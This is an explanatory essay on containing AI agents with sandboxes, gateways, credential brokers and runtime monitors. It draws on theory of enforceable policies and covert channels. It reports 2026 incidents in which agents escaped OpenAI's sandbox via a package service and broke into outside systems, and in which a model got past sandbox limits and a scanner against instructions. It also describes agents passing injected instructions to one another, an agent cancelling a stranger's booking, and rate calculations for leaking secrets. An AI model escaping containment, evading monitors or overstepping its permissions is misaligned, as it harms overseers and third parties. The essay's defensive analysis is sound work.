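Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. The company considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks that code can reach. But it also moved locally installed tool servers outside, and now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install. Adding a powerful tool server therefore gives the agent more authority, regardless of what the virtual machine blocks. Claude Code's sandboxed shell has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, built-in file tools, tool servers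 and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine.

Network access usually goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an *allowlist* of approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must limit both file access and network access. An agent with open network access could send away any secret it can read, and one with open file access could change system files to get around the network limit. The proxy also protects users when an attacker tricks them into typing a malicious instruction. The model has little reason to doubt an instruction from its user, but the proxy blocks unapproved destinations regardless of who asked for them.

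Anthropic concluded from experience that putting a site on an allowlist grants every function available there. If the shop approves a file-storage site, an attacker can use an injection to give the agent the attacker's own account key and have it upload the shop's files to that account. The destination is on the list, so a proxy that checks only destinations lets the upload through. For traffic to its own service, Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session token it issued to that virtual machine.

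The agent may still need a service that requires a password or token. A *credential broker* keeps the real token outside the sandbox and attaches it only to requests that pass its checks. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox contains a limited credential that the broker recognises. If the agent sends code to GitHub, the broker checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the configured branch, before adding the real token. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can misuse the broker within those limits until the session ends, but can't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

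### Staging and committing changes

*Copy-on-write* files give every agent its own copy while using little extra storage. All the sandboxes read from one shared base, and when an agent changes a file, the system puts the new version in that agent's private layer. If the shop's code and libraries take up 10 gigabytes and 20 agents each change 50 megabytes, the total is 11 gigabytes, compared with 200 for 20 full copies. Deleting a layer discards everything the agent did. Comparing the layer with the base gives a list of *staged* changes, which are proposed but have not yet affected anyone.

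The gateway commits a staged change only if the conditions under which people approved it still hold. For a patch $p$, with $v_{\text{base}}$ for the version the agent copied, $v_{\text{now}}$ for the current version and $h$ for the hash, a strict rule is

$$v_{\text{now}} = v_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{tests}(v_{\text{base}} + p) = \text{pass}, \qquad h(p) \in \text{Approved}.$$

If a colleague has merged something in the meantime, the first condition fails. The gateway can then apply the patch to the newer version and rerun the tests. A reviewer may need to look again if the two changes interact.

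Some results involve two outside systems, such as when the shop wants to send a customer a new lid and refund the postage. The gateway first asks both systems to prepare, so the warehouse sets a lid aside and the payment system reserves the money. Once both have confirmed, the gateway records its decision in case it crashes halfway, then tells both to commit. If the warehouse has no lids, the gateway releases the money and nothing changes for the customer. Databases have used this method for decades, but many services have no prepare step. An ordinary email system, for example, just sends the message.

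### Which effects can an owner take back?

An owner's options after a mistake depend on how far the effect has spread.

| What the owner can do | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the effect | The agent deletes a folder in its sandbox | Nothing outside |
| Undo it | The agent changes a delivery address, and the database has kept the old one | A parcel already on its way to the wrong address |
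| Compensate for it | The agent charges a card twice, and the shop returns the money | An overdraft fee or an angry customer |
| Nothing, because no one can recall it | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | The stranger's copy |

An effect can move down this table over time. The shop can revert a merged patch in a minute, but if the patch overpaid 40 customers a day by \$15 each and staff noticed after three days, reverting it wouldn't recover the \$1,800. Staging keeps effects near the top of the table for longer. If the gateway holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, the shop can discard a bad one during that time, though this delays the good ones too.

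Patil, Zhang and colleagues made an early case for building agents around these distinctions in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people find it easier to judge an action's results than the code that would produce them, so a runtime should often let the action run and keep a way to undo it. If the action can't be undone, the runtime should limit the possible damage in advance. Version control can restore files, and a database transaction can stay open until someone approves the result. For web services, GoEX has a model write a reversing call alongside the original.

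This works only if someone checks the result before anyone else relies on it. Deleting a chat message doesn't help if the recipient has already read it. If a model made the wrong call because of an error about how the service works, its reversal may be wrong too, so an owner should test reversing calls on a copy before depending on them.

### Programs that return descriptions of effects

Functional programmers worked on a related problem long before language models. The output of a *pure* function depends only on its inputs, and running it changes nothing outside the function. Such functions are easy to test, but a program that never changed anything would be useless. In the programming language Haskell, a function that needs to write a file returns a value describing the write, and the runtime then carries it out.

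The refund agent could work the same way. Instead of calling its tool, it would return a list:

```
decide(message, records) =
    [Refund(4417, 0.5, LATE), StockMessage(4417, LATE)]
```

The shop could run this on last year's complaints and compare the lists with what its staff did, without issuing any refunds. The runtime could also check the whole list before acting. If ten proposed refunds together exceeded the daily cap, it could hold all ten for review, whereas a monitor that checked requests one at a time might approve the first six before reaching the cap.

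The approach becomes harder when an action's result affects what should follow. If a customer's card has expired, the shop may want to offer store credit. The description then has to include a function that takes the payment system's reply and returns another description. The runtime can inspect the first action, but in general it can't determine what the function will return until the reply arrives. CaMeL's fixed programs involve the same trade-off between how much a plan can adapt and how much of it can be checked beforehand.

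Haskell's compiler rejects a supposedly pure function that tries to write a file, unless the function uses one of a few deliberate loopholes. Python has no such check, so the sandbox has to enforce the rule while the agent's program runs. The program may change thousands of files inside the sandbox and still be pure from the outside, as long as only the description leaves.

### KAIJU

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, apply a similar separation to ordinary tool calls. The model returns a graph of calls that shows which ones need another's result. Ordinary software, which they call an executive kernel, then runs independent calls at the same time and fills in results as they arrive. Further model calls review the evidence and can extend the graph. Before running tool $t$ with arguments $p$ for user $u$, the kernel checks that

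$$t \in S, \qquad I(t,p) \leq \min(\sigma, c_t), \qquad C(t,p,u) = \text{allow}.$$

$S$ is the set of permitted tools. The impact $I$ is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. Whoever starts the task sets the impact ceiling $\sigma$, and the owner can set a lower ceiling $c_t$ for a tool. An outside service decides whether the user may access the resource ($C$). The model controls none of these. If a user asks to delete something in a session with a ceiling of 1, the kernel never runs the deletion.

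The model learns that a blocked call failed but not why, so it can't easily probe the rules for gaps. Withholding the reason also hinders an honest agent. When a call fails, the kernel prompts a model for another approach, and a model that doesn't know the reason may keep proposing variants of something forbidden.

Guerin and Guerin timed KAIJU against an ordinary agent loop that could also make several calls per turn, using 40 queries, ten of each kind. The table gives average times for the fastest of KAIJU's three modes.

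| Kind of query | KAIJU | Ordinary loop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Targeted | 6.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Complex | 9.5 s | 28.9 s |
| Computational | 25.2 s | 43.7 s |

KAIJU returned a result for all ten computational queries and the loop for eight. Part of KAIJU's speed may come from using a cheaper model, since it reviewed evidence with GPT-4.1-mini, while the loop used GPT-4.1 for everything. On complex queries, KAIJU's most thorough mode took 33.5 seconds, longer than the loop. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning, another KAIJU mode answered 20 correctly and the loop 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

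These results suggest that taking execution away from the model need not slow an agent down. They don't measure the effect of the permission checks, because both systems used the same ones. Guerin and Guerin say the gate adds less than a millisecond, but they didn't test how much legitimate work it blocks or whether it stops attacks. The models that review evidence read whatever the tools return, so an injection could still lead them to add permitted but harmful calls.

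KAIJU also has to rate the impact of shell commands, which it does by matching patterns in their text. A command that deletes files can be written in many ways, and a list of patterns will miss some. A sandbox-and-gateway design doesn't need to rate commands that can affect only a disposable copy.

### Fewer permission prompts in Claude Code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. It then added a sandbox, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Commands in the sandbox can write to the project folder but have no network access by default.

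Someone who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16, which is few enough to read properly. The figure measures interruptions, not whether the agent did less damage or finished more work. Anthropic observed that experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. They seem to prefer watching for trouble to approving every step. A sandbox makes this safer because most mistakes they notice late have affected only the project folder.

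The reduction also depends on how well the sandbox fits the job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance," because someone has to configure each new capability.

### What a copy lacks

The agent's copy starts to go out of date as soon as the runtime makes it. If colleagues merge conflicting changes independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives during $T$ hours of work is

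$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If a conflicting change arrives every ten hours on average, a one-hour job has about a 10% chance of a conflict and an eight-hour job has about a 55% chance. After a conflict, the agent has to redo some of its work on a newer copy. An owner can reduce the problem by asking for several small patches, but some changes are hard to split.

The sandbox also can't contain the real payment system, so the shop has to supply an imitation. If the imitation accepts refunds to any card but the real system rejects expired ones, the agent's code will pass every test and then fail for customers whose cards have expired. As with AlphaEvolve's simulator, a long search makes this kind of failure more likely. Replaying recorded responses from the real system helps with cases the shop has already seen. For other cases, the gateway could first apply a merged change to 1% of orders and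 stop if errors rise.

Some tasks require live data. For example, a fault that appears only when thousands of customers are shopping at once may never occur in the copy. The gateway can allow read-only queries to the live system, and Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to live systems. But anything the agent reads could leak through any of its outputs, so the shop would have to decide whether a patch may leave the sandbox after the agent has seen real customer records.

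Human review may limit the design more than any of these. If each agent finishes a patch every ten minutes and a programmer needs 30 minutes to review one, ten agents produce 480 patches in an eight-hour day and the programmer reviews 16. The shop could let ordinary code approve low-risk changes, such as corrections to the text of a help page, and have the programmer review only changes to payments. If it instead urges the programmer to go faster, the programmer will probably start approving nearly every patch, much as Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests.

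### OpenAI's research environment

OpenAI used a version of this design to train and evaluate its models. Its August 2026 technical report on a security incident describes a separate container for each run. An agent inside could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, while OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. The rules varied by workload, and some runs had no internet access or tools.

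Most agents that needed a package got it from an internal mirror, which keeps its own copies of public software, instead of from public sites. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules. A mirror is itself a complicated gateway, and in July 2026 agents exploited flaws in one to reach the internet, a failure the next section examines.

OpenAI then paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that stricter isolation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then, the company had restored a more limited way to run code, but many workloads involving its Astra models had yet to move to the new environment. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

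In October OpenAI went further and removed live web access from all frontier training, a change it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now search and browse a cached copy of the web. Isolation is still incomplete because tests need some outside connections to run, and staff need some to monitor them. Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations the same month.

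OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes offline training as part of a broader policy. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. The three layers of isolation are a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine around it, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

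The drawbacks OpenAI has described are delays, engineering work and computing power. Neither Constantin nor 日本時事新聞 reports a measurement of how offline training affects a model's usefulness. A cached web is probably good enough for learning to search and read. It is less suitable for learning to fill in forms, log in or recover when a site changes during a task, because a stored page can't respond to what the agent does.

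OpenAI lifts these restrictions once employees start using its models for ordinary work. After a safety review, a model leaves the isolated environment and may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. It tests the model's alignment beforehand, monitors everything the model does, and normally requires an automatic review of risky actions by its coding agent.

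## What checking each action can and cannot guarantee

A monitor that reviews an agent's requests as they arrive can enforce some rules perfectly but cannot enforce others at all, however carefully programmers write it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which rules a monitor cannot enforce if it works by watching a program run and halting it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, most operating systems' access checks and the shop's refund monitor all work this way.

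### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

The monitor knows what the agent has done so far. It doesn't know what the agent will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Each run (everything the agent does from start to finish) obeys or breaks the rule regardless of what happens in other runs.
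2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule. With $\tau$ for the beginning of a run and $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, the last two conditions are

$$\neg \hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg \hat P(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad \neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for some } i.$$

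A rule that meets all three is a *safety property*. Informally, it forbids some event that happens at a definite point.

| Rule for the shop | What the monitor would need to know | Can it enforce the rule exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund on an order that has not shipped | This request and the order's record | Yes |
| Refunds total at most \$500 a day | Today's earlier refunds | Yes, if it has memory |
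| Every honest complaint eventually gets a refund | What the agent will do later | No |
| Messages reveal nothing about the customer's account | What the agent would have sent for a different account | No |

To enforce the daily cap, the monitor must store only the total $r$ it has approved since midnight. It approves a new refund of $x$ dollars if $r + x \leq 500$, and then adds $x$ to $r$. After \$470 of refunds, a request for \$30 passes and one for \$31 fails. A monitor without memory could enforce the cap only by banning all refunds, because even 17 refunds of \$30 come to \$510. Basin and colleagues (2012) count access rules that depend on history among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

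The cap holds only if every refund counts towards the same total. If the shop runs two copies of the monitor and each keeps its own count, the real limit is \$1,000. If the monitor updates the total only after the payment system confirms a refund, several requests sent at once could all pass. Schneider adds that the program must be unable to alter the monitor, and that the monitor must recognise every way of doing what the rule forbids. A ban on sending messages blocks only the sending operations on the monitor's list, which may miss some deep in the system.

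No monitor of this kind can ensure that every honest customer gets paid. The agent could still pay after any delay, so no delay proves a violation. A ten-day deadline would make late payment a definite violation, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor halted the agent.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can halt a program, insert actions, or suppress actions while the program continues. Suppose the shop never wants to charge a customer for a replacement lid without ordering one from the warehouse. If the agent charges the customer first, the run breaks this rule until the agent orders the lid. A monitor that can only halt the program has to refuse the charge, because the agent might stop before ordering the lid. A monitor that can also suppress and insert actions can hold the charge until the agent orders the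 lid, then send both requests. Telling the agent that the monitor has denied a request, so that the agent can try something else, doesn't alone make any more rules enforceable.

Denying a command can also do harm, so it is a safe default only when doing nothing is safe. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or denies the agent's commands. In a few runs, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then denied Claude's command to stop it.

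### Rules about what messages reveal

Suppose the shop also lets its agent send the parcel carrier a code with each claim, either LATE or DAMAGED, on condition that the codes reveal nothing about the customer's account. An attacker takes control of the agent and has it send LATE for customers who have spent more than \$1,000 at the shop and DAMAGED for everyone else. The monitor sees LATE, which an uncompromised agent might also have sent. It can't determine whether the code leaks anything, because that depends on what the agent would have sent if the customer had spent less, and the monitor observes only what the agent did send.

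Clarkson and Schneider named rules of this sort in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary rule determines whether a single run is acceptable, while a *hyperproperty* determines whether a whole system is acceptable, treating the system as the set of all its possible runs. Noninterference, the test from the section on boundaries, is a hyperproperty. So is a requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

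For the carrier's codes, a simple version of the rule says that for any two runs $t$ and $t'$,

$$\text{public}(t) = \text{public}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{sent}(t) = \text{sent}(t'),$$

where "public" means everything the agent received apart from the private account data. Two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that when violations never need more than $k$ runs, the rule becomes an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. The shop could therefore give two copies of the agent the same complaint, different spending histories and the same random choices, and compare their codes. This would catch only leaks that its test complaints happened to trigger. To rule out the rest, someone would have to prove something about the language model itself.

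A monitor that sees only one run can instead enforce a stricter rule, for example that the agent sends no codes after it has read the account. This rule also blocks codes that leak nothing. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule of this kind. The fences in the section on fixed plans are one example.

Blocking more actions can create a leak, though it can't cause a violation of a safety property, because removing runs from a system can't make the remaining ones break the rule. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that its possible outputs not depend on secrets. If someone removes the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret. The shop could make a similar mistake if its monitor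 blocked refunds on accounts under investigation for fraud, because customers whose refunds never arrived could infer that they were being investigated.

### Confinement and covert channels

An owner who can't prevent every leak may still be able to limit how much data gets out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass that data to the program's author. The customer can detect poor work from wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

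Lampson divided leaks into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places where the program can write data that others later read, such as a temporary file. *Legitimate channels* carry information that has to go out, such as the bill for the program's services. Even a bill in a strictly limited format can carry a few bits or tens of bits of the customer's data, about as much as the refund tool's 12-bit calls. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily a program loads a shared machine. A refund agent has a covert channel if a customer can see how long each refund takes.

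The simplest solution is to forbid the program any contact with other programs, but Lampson dismissed this as impractical. The alternative is *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can compute the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down to match a running time the customer specified. The shop could mask its refunds similarly, by having ordinary code set the fraction and release all of a day's refunds at 6 p.m. in a fixed order. The timing of the refunds would then reveal nothing about the agent's reasoning, but the choice of which complaints to accept still could.

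Complete masking can be expensive, so Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Even a slow channel can carry a lot. Suppose an attacker controls the agent and can observe one yes-or-no decision a minute, such as whether a small refund on one of the attacker's own orders goes through. If the agent can choose each answer freely, the channel carries

$$60 \times 24 = 1{,}440 \text{ bits a day}.$$

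At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 256 minutes, or under four and a half hours, and every one of those decisions could pass the monitor.

Random errors slow the attacker down but don't close the channel. If one answer in ten arrives flipped, each carries at most

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

so the key takes at least eight hours. Lampson observed that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however small the program's effect on the system is, as long as it isn't zero.

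Limiting the agent to one such decision an hour would leave 24 bits a day, and leaking the whole key would take almost 11 days. If the shop replaced the key daily, the attacker would learn at most 24 of each key's 256 bits. A rate limit protects short secrets much less, since a four-digit PIN would still leak in 14 hours. It is better to keep the secret out of the sandbox, as a credential broker does.

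### Flaws in the gateway itself

All of these limits assume that the gateway works as intended. A narrow gateway protects its owner only if four assumptions hold, and each of them failed at least once in 2026. The gateway's software must be sound, and requests with valid arguments must also be appropriate. Steps that are harmless individually must not cause harm together. Finally, whoever reads the agent's output must not follow instructions hidden in it.

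The best-known failure, in July 2026, involved the software. OpenAI later reported that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations left their sandbox through a complex, shared package service they were permitted to use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Standard virtual machines may have too many flaws as well. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber by the security firm Trail of Bits. (Bruce Schneier, a security writer, is not the Schneider of the theorem.) The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the *attack surface*, the amount of software an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Even giving the machine a display adds to it. A gateway that accepts only an order number, a fraction and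 a reason code needs much less software, so a programmer has a better chance of finding its mistakes.

Other boundaries failed because someone had set them up wrongly. Willison reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached other organisations' real systems. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner meant that it did. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that the affected organisations hadn't noticed either. A reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six.

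The coalition, CoSAI (2026), recommends testing a sandbox's restrictions before each run, which could have revealed the open connection. It also recommends recording blocked requests and other signs of probing in logs that the agent can't edit, and raising an alarm when they appear. It doesn't think anyone can promise flawless software, but an owner can fix known flaws by a deadline and keep the attack surface small.

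### Valid requests that are still wrong

While booking a gym class, a consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. CoSAI uses the case to distinguish containment from authority. The agent didn't escape from anything; it had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, and a sandbox that allowed that access would also have allowed the cancellation. The agent's permissions specified which operation it could call but not whose reservation it could cancel.

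A typed effector could fail in the same way, since a stranger's reservation number fits the declared form as well as the user's own. CoSAI therefore recommends that every permission specify who may take which action, on which resource, and under what conditions. A monitor should check all of this on every call, and an agent that delegates work should never pass on more authority than it has. The refund tool's account check follows part of this advice.

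That check would have stopped the gym cancellation, but it doesn't stop a refund to a customer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken, because the request doesn't show the lamp's actual condition. The shop can ask for a photograph or wait until the lamp is returned, but both take up honest customers' time, and a photograph can be faked. For a \$20 lamp, it may be cheaper to accept some fraud and rely on the cap to limit the losses.

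### Harm from a series of acceptable steps

An agent's requests can all pass their checks and still lead to a result its owner would have refused. OpenAI observed this in the long-running model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public posting on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark and spent about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other participants had already read it, and several later record-setting entries used its method. One of those entries came from an agent that ran a rival company's model and credited the posting.

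In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way to continue that the scanner didn't recognise. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions can't reveal what the model is working towards over a long sequence. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence so far and can stop the session and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because OpenAI's models had tended to lose track of them on long runs.

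OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. The replay is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI gives no detection rates and the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way.

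Schneider's result allows for such a monitor. If the owner can specify a harmful sequence exactly, a monitor with memory can refuse the request that would complete it, just as the daily cap refuses the refund that would exceed \$500. But nobody can list every harmful sequence in advance, so OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and honest work can show the same signs. Suppose it wrongly stops one honest step in 1,000, independently each time. A run of 2,000 steps then has a

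$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

chance of at least one needless interruption. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's output

The coding agent from the previous section submits its patch with a short summary. If a second agent reviews the patches, a coding agent captured by an injection could use the summary to ask for approval, much as a captured refund agent could persuade an approver to exceed the cap. The gateway would pass the summary on because it is valid text.

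In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green considers what happens when many agents can reach one another this way. He says the essay mainly assesses other people's arguments. Green thinks the incidents known by September 2026 may be a small part of the total, and notes that agents were still escaping. OpenAI paused some training again that month after an agent reached an outside chatbot. Green also criticises the company's response before the July break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting messages to other agents, but the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service.

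Green's most important point for sandbox designers, in a passage that Willison quotes, is that isolating each agent didn't keep the agents from influencing one another. The agents left instructions in a shared store of software packages that changed what other agents did. Green compares this to a computer worm, which needs a message that takes over its reader and a reader that passes the message on. Personal agents that share email, chat and documents could meet both conditions. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying injections, but Green knew of no such injections outside experiments.

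Whether such a message spreads depends on how many agents read it and how many obey. Suppose each captured agent's message reaches 20 others. If 4% of them obey, each capture leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the spread dies out. If 6% obey, each leads to 1.2 more, and the tenth round captures about six times as many agents as the first message did. A defence that stops most injections could therefore limit the spread to a few agents when it would otherwise keep growing. Typed output avoids the problem where the task allows it.

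### Would simpler gateways be enough?

One reply to Green is that a package service is a poor example of a narrow gateway, because it runs a lot of software and, in this case, many agents could write to it. Before an agent starts, the owner could instead give its sandbox a separate, read-only copy of the packages it is likely to need. Agents then couldn't use the package store to leave things for one another, and they would have no live service to attack. If an agent needed another package, it could request it by name and version, and ordinary code outside the sandbox would fetch it if it was on an approved list. If the package wasn't on the list, work would stop.

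OpenAI moved partly in this direction in early July, before the break-in. It removed a shared credential from new research work and restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the package service. Days later, agents got out through a different flaw in the same service. Restricting requests to a complex, shared service was not enough to contain them, but that doesn't show how a simple gateway without shared state would have performed.

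The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked most networks if given suitable tools. He thinks the escape surprised only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better than they were. If he is right, the incident is stronger evidence about one sandbox than about sandboxes in general. But the virtual-machine test that Schneier quotes suggests many other sandbox owners have the same problem, since they also use standard software.

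Simpler gateways would not prevent the gym cancellation or the false claim about a lamp, because neither involved a broken boundary. They also suit some jobs much better than others. A coding agent can work from its own copy of everything and submit one patch, but an assistant that answers email has to read what strangers write and send text to people whose own agents may read it. The mailbox is shared state, and the assistant can't do its job without it.

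## Tasks that need actions nobody listed in advance

The refund agent can manage with one tool partly because the shop decided in advance what the job was. Customers may have agents too, and their jobs are harder to define in advance. Suppose a customer bought a television three weeks ago, the store has since cut its price by \$300, and she asks her agent to get the difference back. The agent may have to find the receipt in her email, log in to the store's website, discover that price-match claims go through a chat window, answer a clerk's questions, and decide what to do when the clerk offers \$200 in store credit. She couldn't have listed those steps beforehand, because many of them depend on how the store handles the claim.

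### Where a short list falls short

A typed effector needs a program that can carry out the request, but a lot of software offers only a screen. An agent can use such software the way a person does, with the runtime sending the model a picture of the screen and the model replying with mouse clicks and keystrokes. On a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, click(x, y) has only about two million forms, or 21 bits, but what it can do depends on what is under the pointer. A click on one spot might open a receipt or, after the page has changed, close the customer's account, and a monitor that receives only coordinates can't distinguish the two. A developer could instead give the agent a login that can open claims but can't change payment details, if the software offers one.

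Errands across several accounts need several actions each, whereas the value formula in an earlier section assumed that one action finishes a task. Suppose an errand takes five actions and fails if any of them is missing. If the agent's list covers 90% of the actions that errands call for, and the gaps fall at random, it can finish only

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of them. To finish 90% of errands, the list would have to cover about 98% of actions. Real gaps probably cluster in unusual errands, which would make the loss smaller.

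Negotiation requires free text because no set of stock messages covers everything a store clerk might ask. The customer's runtime can still separate talking from committing. The agent can write anything in the chat, but it can accept an offer only through a typed operation, and ordinary code rejects any offer below the customer's minimum. The model never sees that minimum, so it can't reveal that the customer would settle for \$200. This separation fails if the store treats a chat message such as "fine, \$50 will do" as binding.

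Fixed plans also fail for conversations. If each reply from the clerk could be one of five kinds, six replies allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ different conversations, too many for a planner to write out beforehand. This is less of a problem for a fixed list of actions, because in most of those conversations the assistant does the same few things, such as sending a message or attaching a document, in a different order. The list fails only when a reply requires an action that isn't on it, for example when the clerk wants the customer to install the store's app.

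### What the demand for personal agents shows

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) advertises almost exactly this errand for dots, the company's personal agents. A dot might notice that a television its user bought is now \$300 cheaper, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists travel arrangements and debugging as uses, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents dots as a rival to Muse, Meta's personal agent.

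Large companies are competing over such products, presumably because they expect many people to want errands done. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered Dots only to Pro subscribers in September and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan in December. OpenAI said efficiency improvements made this possible, so the wider release reflects lower costs as well as demand.

Adoption is evidence about the whole bundle of permissions. It suggests that $V(A)$, the value of everything the agent can do, is high. The case for a particular permission $a$ depends on

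$$V(A) - V(A \setminus \{a\}),$$

the value lost by removing it, which could be zero even in a very popular product. Buyers also can't show a preference for a narrower agent if nobody sells one. A company could measure the difference by withholding one permission from a random group of consenting users and counting the errands that fail.

Dots also act under some restrictions. Ortiz reports that purchases through Wallet, a payment feature, need the user's approval. A dot can work freely on its own computer while the user controls at least some of what it does elsewhere. But it can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and may then be able to do most of what its user can. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend.

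### What deployed agents do

Businesses have mostly chosen narrower agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed systems. The survey analysis covers the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 deployed systems with data on how many steps the agent took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five.

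Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each step. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it kept the agent in a sandbox with strict automatic checks. Another agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but can't change the systems. Reading was less restricted than making changes, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

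These systems show that companies find narrow agents useful. Among builders who had compared an agent with other software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent. But the study can't show what the same companies would gain from broader agents, and it leaves out jobs that nobody automated because no short list of actions would cover them. In five of the 20 cases, fitting the agent into older systems, with their security and compliance rules, limited what it could do or where the team could use it. The study also doesn't report success rates, and three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark for measuring them.

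Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more activity in less depth. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

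That last figure is a share of calls. If a task takes 100 calls and irreversible ones occur at random, then

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

of tasks contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but many tasks could still depend on one. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a long session contributes hundreds of calls, so the sample says little about personal errands. Human involvement also fell with difficulty, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

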